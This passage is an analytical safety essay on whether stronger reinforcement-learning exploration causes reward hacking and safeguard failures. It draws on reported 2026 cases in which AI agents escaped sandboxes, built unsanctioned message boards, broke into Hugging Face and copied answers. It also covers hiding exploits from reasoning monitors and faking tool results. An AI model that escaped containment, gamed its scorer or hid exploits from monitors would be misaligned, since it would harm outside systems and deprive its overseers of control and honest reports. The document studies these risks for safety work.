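Raising the temperature may favour exploits over honest solutions when the exploits are short. In the earlier three-token example, a temperature of 1.5 made the rarest token 8.6 times likelier. An exploit that depends on one such token would become more likely, while a long proof would become less likely to succeed. If all the exploits in Lyu and colleagues' untouched model became 8.6 times likelier, their combined exposure would rise from 0.03 to about 0.26, and 300 rewards would take about 1,200 steps instead of 10,000. This calculation only illustrates the effect, since Lyu and colleagues kept the temperature at 1.

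The evidence for novelty rewards is clearer in automated red-teaming, where one model is rewarded for writing prompts that make another model misbehave. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few prompts that work. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) added rewards for novelty and found a wider range of successful prompts. Some worked on a chat model already trained to avoid harmful responses.

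This shows that novelty rewards can uncover more distinct failures when the goal is to find failures. None of the exploit studies by Lyu, Deng, Helff, Golechha, or Çağatan and Zhao and their colleagues tested a novelty bonus in ordinary training, with or without a correctness gate.

A greater variety of exploits could delay exploitation early in training but make it more likely later. If 1% of rollouts are exploits, spread evenly over ten kinds, each kind has a tenth of the exposure that a single kind with the same acceptance rate would have, so the first one should take longer to take off. But ten kinds are more likely than one to include an exploit that the verifier almost always accepts, and exploits of that sort took over later in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

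## The argument that stronger exploration will cause more safeguard failures

An exploit that fools a reward check may spoil a training run and harm nothing outside it. A wider worry is that stronger exploration will also lead models past the measures that contain them. The argument has five premises:

1. Training environments and safeguards contain flaws that nobody has found.
2. Stronger exploration and more compute bring rarer behaviours within reach, including ones that use those flaws.
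3. Training amplifies whatever earns reward.
4. Habits that a model learns from flaws in training carry over to safeguards in use.
5. Models find flaws faster than developers repair them.

A wider search would find more undiscovered flaws, and reward would reinforce exploiting them, so training would produce more exploits. The problem would extend to models in use if this behaviour carried over from training, and slow repair of the flaws would make it last. Safeguards can also fail without carry-over, because a sandbox is itself a safeguard and an agent can break out of one during training.

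### Who argues for it and who resists it

The argument draws on two older ideas. One is the security mindset, security engineers' habit of assuming that an attacker will look for the one mistake nobody checked for. OpenAI applies this to AI agents in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which followed an attack by its own agents in July. The report warns that a group of agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfectly configured system, and that nobody should assume any one control is fully robust.

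The other idea is that developers can inspect the examples a model imitates, but not the methods it will find through reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues argue that developers can no longer expect to fix every loophole in advance, as models grow more capable and training environments become more like real work. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, calls it "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last.

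OpenAI also makes the fullest case against this argument. It describes the attack as an outlier that came from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which models kept working on impossible tasks for a very long time and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. It says it has patched the vast majority of the exploits it has observed, and that the safeguards in its products would have flagged what the agents did. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, although its report also contains much of the evidence against it. Deng and colleagues take a middle position, expecting some loopholes to remain but arguing that developers can choose training recipes that delay the exploits.

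### Training and evaluation in the 2026 cases

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards" so that the test could measure their full abilities. Related cases occurred during training, before and after the attack.

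| 2026 | What the agents did | Setting | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get round network limits for missing files, and left notes asking other agents for help | Training | A team noticed related activity around 26 May |
| 26 June–5 July | Took control of a shared service for installing software | Evaluation | Let the test continue after an alert on 27 June, then took the service offline on 5 July |
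| 8–13 July | Reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Evaluation | Linked the attack to its agents on 20 July |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | Evaluation | Stopped the test and began rebuilding the systems |
| September | Got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot | Training | Paused work on its most capable models |

CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports that the September case happened during reinforcement learning. The date of the case is less clear. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September, but The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the end of the 11-day pause to 1 October, so the pause would have begun around 20 September.

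None of the three causes that OpenAI names for the July attack is an exploration setting, such as a sampling temperature, an entropy bonus or a novelty reward. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, but the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how training had produced that behaviour (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained the main model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. It is still unclear from these cases whether exploration techniques contributed.

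METR writes that an impossible task drives agents "to explore widely" for ways to cheat. That exploration happens within a single rollout, whereas a temperature schedule or novelty bonus changes what a model tries across many rollouts. Training may connect the two kinds of exploration by rewarding long searches that succeed, but a developer could get a very persistent agent without using any of these techniques.

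### Flaws that nobody has found

The claim that such flaws exist is the easiest part of the argument to defend. In July, the agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's software. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it set teams of agents to attack its strengthened research systems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune, they found misconfigured services and more unknown flaws in open-source software, which let agents escape sandboxes and reach the live internet.

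Faulty tasks are common too. In OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) across many attempts. METR reports that the benchmark's creators think about 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way. If both figures are right, models must have reached some correct answers in unintended ways.

The number of flaws depends heavily on the environment. A proof checker with no network connection gives a model far less to attack than a virtual machine that can install software. Developers therefore have some control over how far this premise holds, and OpenAI has since cut outbound network access across its research systems. But the tasks developers most want agents to learn need files, browsers and other services. OpenAI says the scale of its training runs, unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations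 make it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

### How a rare exploit comes within reach

Exploration techniques could reach new exploits even though most of them sharpen what a model already does more than they expand it. An exploit need not lie outside the base model's effective support. It only has to be rare enough for developers to have missed it and common enough to appear somewhere in millions of rollouts. It may also be much easier than the honest solution, which cannot succeed if the task is impossible.

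The July figures fit this reply. No model had solved 22% of the tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been very hard rather than impossible, but an agent that keeps failing has the same reason to try something else in either case.

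Longer rollouts also make rare behaviours more likely to occur. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying something forbidden at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is 1.5% over 150 steps and 63% over 10,000 steps. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during internal use, the persistence of a model trained for long tasks gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Tests before deployment had not caught some of these kinds of failure, so OpenAI paused access to the model.

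Agents can also build on one another's progress. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even with a very long run. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Much like the stored programs in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' experiment, the board let each newcomer start from what others had found.

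Impossible tasks, long rollouts and shared progress are much better evidence for the premise's claim about compute than for its claim about exploration techniques. They also do not show whether reinforcement learning had expanded what the main model could do. METR could not sample that model to compare it with an earlier version, because OpenAI had restricted access to the main model after the incident.

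### What reward amplifies

GRPO amplifies a behaviour only if it earns more reward than its group's average, so it is slightly too broad to say that training amplifies whatever earns reward. On a task with no honest solution, an exploit that is the only rewarded response in its group gets the largest advantage possible for a group of that size. Broken tasks therefore do more to teach exploits than one would expect from their number.

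OpenAI found examples of this in the training runs behind its main July model. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original and copied the answer, and the reward reinforced the copying. In another, the task required a specific time on a social media post, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time directly, which also earned a positive reward.

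OpenAI then reviewed the models' written reasoning from past runs and found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had also increased over at least part of one of those runs. The premise predicts both trends, but there was no control run to compare them with. The model was also becoming more capable during training, which could have increased the probing by itself. A second run with the flaws removed would separate the two explanations. Helff and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a small scale with their pair of verifiers.

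During one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing other agents data they were not meant to have, rose sharply. A developer who counted only the total number of incidents would have missed this increase.

### Carry-over from training to safeguards in use

Evidence is mixed on whether exploits learned in training lead to misbehaviour elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned exploits in coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When Golechha and colleagues repeated the work with open models, the models consistently learned the exploits but did not consistently become misaligned.

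Their overall score averages six tests. Some models learned of the exploits only from invented documents, not also from their prompts. The highest score among these models was 12.8%, for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, and 10.8 of those points came from a single test in which the model could frame a colleague. The test closest to defeating a safeguard measures whether a model disrupts a monitor. The 12 runs in their results tables scored between 1% and 18% on it.

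Golechha and colleagues also ran the same training with the exploits disabled. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had a significantly higher misalignment score when it could learn the exploits. The evidence for the 7-billion-parameter model was weaker because it also became more misaligned in the control run. For two of the four models, fine-tuning on the documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning. Learning an exploit does not always make a model more misaligned in general. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, learned to exploit when it had both the documents and a prompt describing the exploits, yet its misalignment score fell significantly.

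There is better evidence that behaviour carries over between similar settings. OpenAI trained its main July model during the weeks when agents could use an unintended message board and reach the internet. After OpenAI closed the first board, agents running this model built another in the same software service during the July evaluation. OpenAI thinks training had made the idea more readily available to them. It attributes part of the habit to legitimate training with a tool for working with other agents, so removing every exploit from training might not have prevented the behaviour.

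METR found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answers ExploitGym required, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online. On METR's account, the agents were treating the supposed oversight as another obstacle to a passing score. That is close to the habit the argument predicts, though it appeared in a test and was aimed at an automated scorer rather than at people.

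Safeguards in OpenAI's products seem to reduce the problem greatly. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each rollout tested. These preliminary results come from OpenAI's own experiments and mostly concern behaviour the company already knew to look for.

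Cutting each agent's chance of finding a way out a hundredfold may also cut a group's chance by less. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, and any discovery spreads to the others. The group is then almost certain to find one. If each agent's chance is a hundred times lower, the group still finds a way out about 10% of the time. Keeping agents from communicating would remove this effect, but the July agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

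### Whether repair can keep up

Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 account by Anthropic in which exploits and environment flaws had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. OpenAI had a similar experience in July. It blocked the agents' first routes through the software service on 5 and 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July.

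Part of the delay came from people's decisions rather than the agents' speed. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. When an alert led staff to the message board on 27 June, they advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI says its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it designed that monitoring with hindsight. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) explains that staff must now pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

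A fairly weak monitor can stop an exploit from spreading through training. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, an exploit spread rapidly only after it had been rewarded at least 234 times. A monitor that caught each rewarded attempt with an independent probability of just 1% would have a 90% chance of catching at least one before then. At 5%, detection would be almost certain. But a monitor with a blind spot might miss every attempt. And if the exploit is a break-in, a single attempt can do the damage long before training makes the behaviour common.

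Monitors can also become less effective. Deng and colleagues warn that adding a monitor to the reward may train a model to hide its exploits. Golechha and colleagues found that when the KL penalty was high, models more often used an exploit without mentioning it in their reasoning, which would make a monitor that reads the reasoning less useful. A monitor that only stops runs and doesn't affect the reward puts less pressure on the model to hide its exploits.

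Monitors also need accurate records. METR found faked tool-call results in about 7% of the agent transcripts it examined, all of them apparently small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR.

An audit before training can rank the exploits that a verifier is likely to reward, as Lyu and colleagues did, but it covers only the exploits the auditor thought to include. Researchers can train a model to under-explore and so resist further reinforcement learning. *Exploration Hacking* calls the risk of such resistance real but currently manageable.

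OpenAI has shown that it can stop its runs. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model behind the attack. It paused training for two weeks in August, and it stopped work on its most capable models again after the September breach. The August pause did not prevent that breach, which is evidence that repairs were still not keeping up with new failures. However, the breach was brief and gave only limited internet access, and OpenAI resumed training with tighter network restrictions.

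Singh reports that on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This confirms that flaws remained, but when testers report a flaw before an agent uses it, developers can fix it first. To settle whether models find flaws faster than developers fix them, developers would need to publish how many flaws testers find first, how many agents find first, and how long each goes unfixed.

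### Comparing the techniques by the risk they add

The ratings below are inferred from how each technique works and from experiments on exploits, not from a direct comparison of safeguard failures.

| Technique | How it could add to safeguard failures | Inferred added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Makes single tokens more random, which rarely produces a long, coherent plan | Low |
| Higher sampling temperature | May favour short exploits over long honest solutions | Low to moderate |
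| Novelty bonus | Gives extra reward to any unfamiliar exploit that the verifier accepts | Moderate |
| Self-play | Lets the model shape its own tasks, which may include programs the training system runs | Moderate |
| More steps or rollouts | Gives each rare exploit more chances to appear and earn reward | Moderate |
| Alternating distillation and reinforcement learning | Copies any exploit that the filter misses into the next model | Moderate, or high with a weak filter |
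| Tool use | Lets an action take effect before anyone has scored it | High |

Tool use ranks highest because it changes what a single successful exploit can do. All the cases from May to September involved agents with tools, and a text-only model that sampled the same ideas could not have acted on them. The other techniques mainly affect how soon an exploit appears or how widely training spreads it, so their risk depends on what the model has access to. For example, a high sampling temperature is a minor concern for a model that writes proofs but a greater one for an agent that can delete files.

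Combining techniques may matter more than any one of them. Zhai and colleagues gave rollouts a bonus for retrieving paragraphs that no other rollout had found, even when the answer was wrong. This is harmless when the tool can only look up paragraphs. For an agent with a command line, the same rule would reward opening files or contacting systems that no other rollout had touched, and OpenAI saw this kind of probing increase during training. Restricting the bonus to rollouts that complete the task within their permitted limits would remove that incentive, provided the check on those limits has no exploitable flaw.
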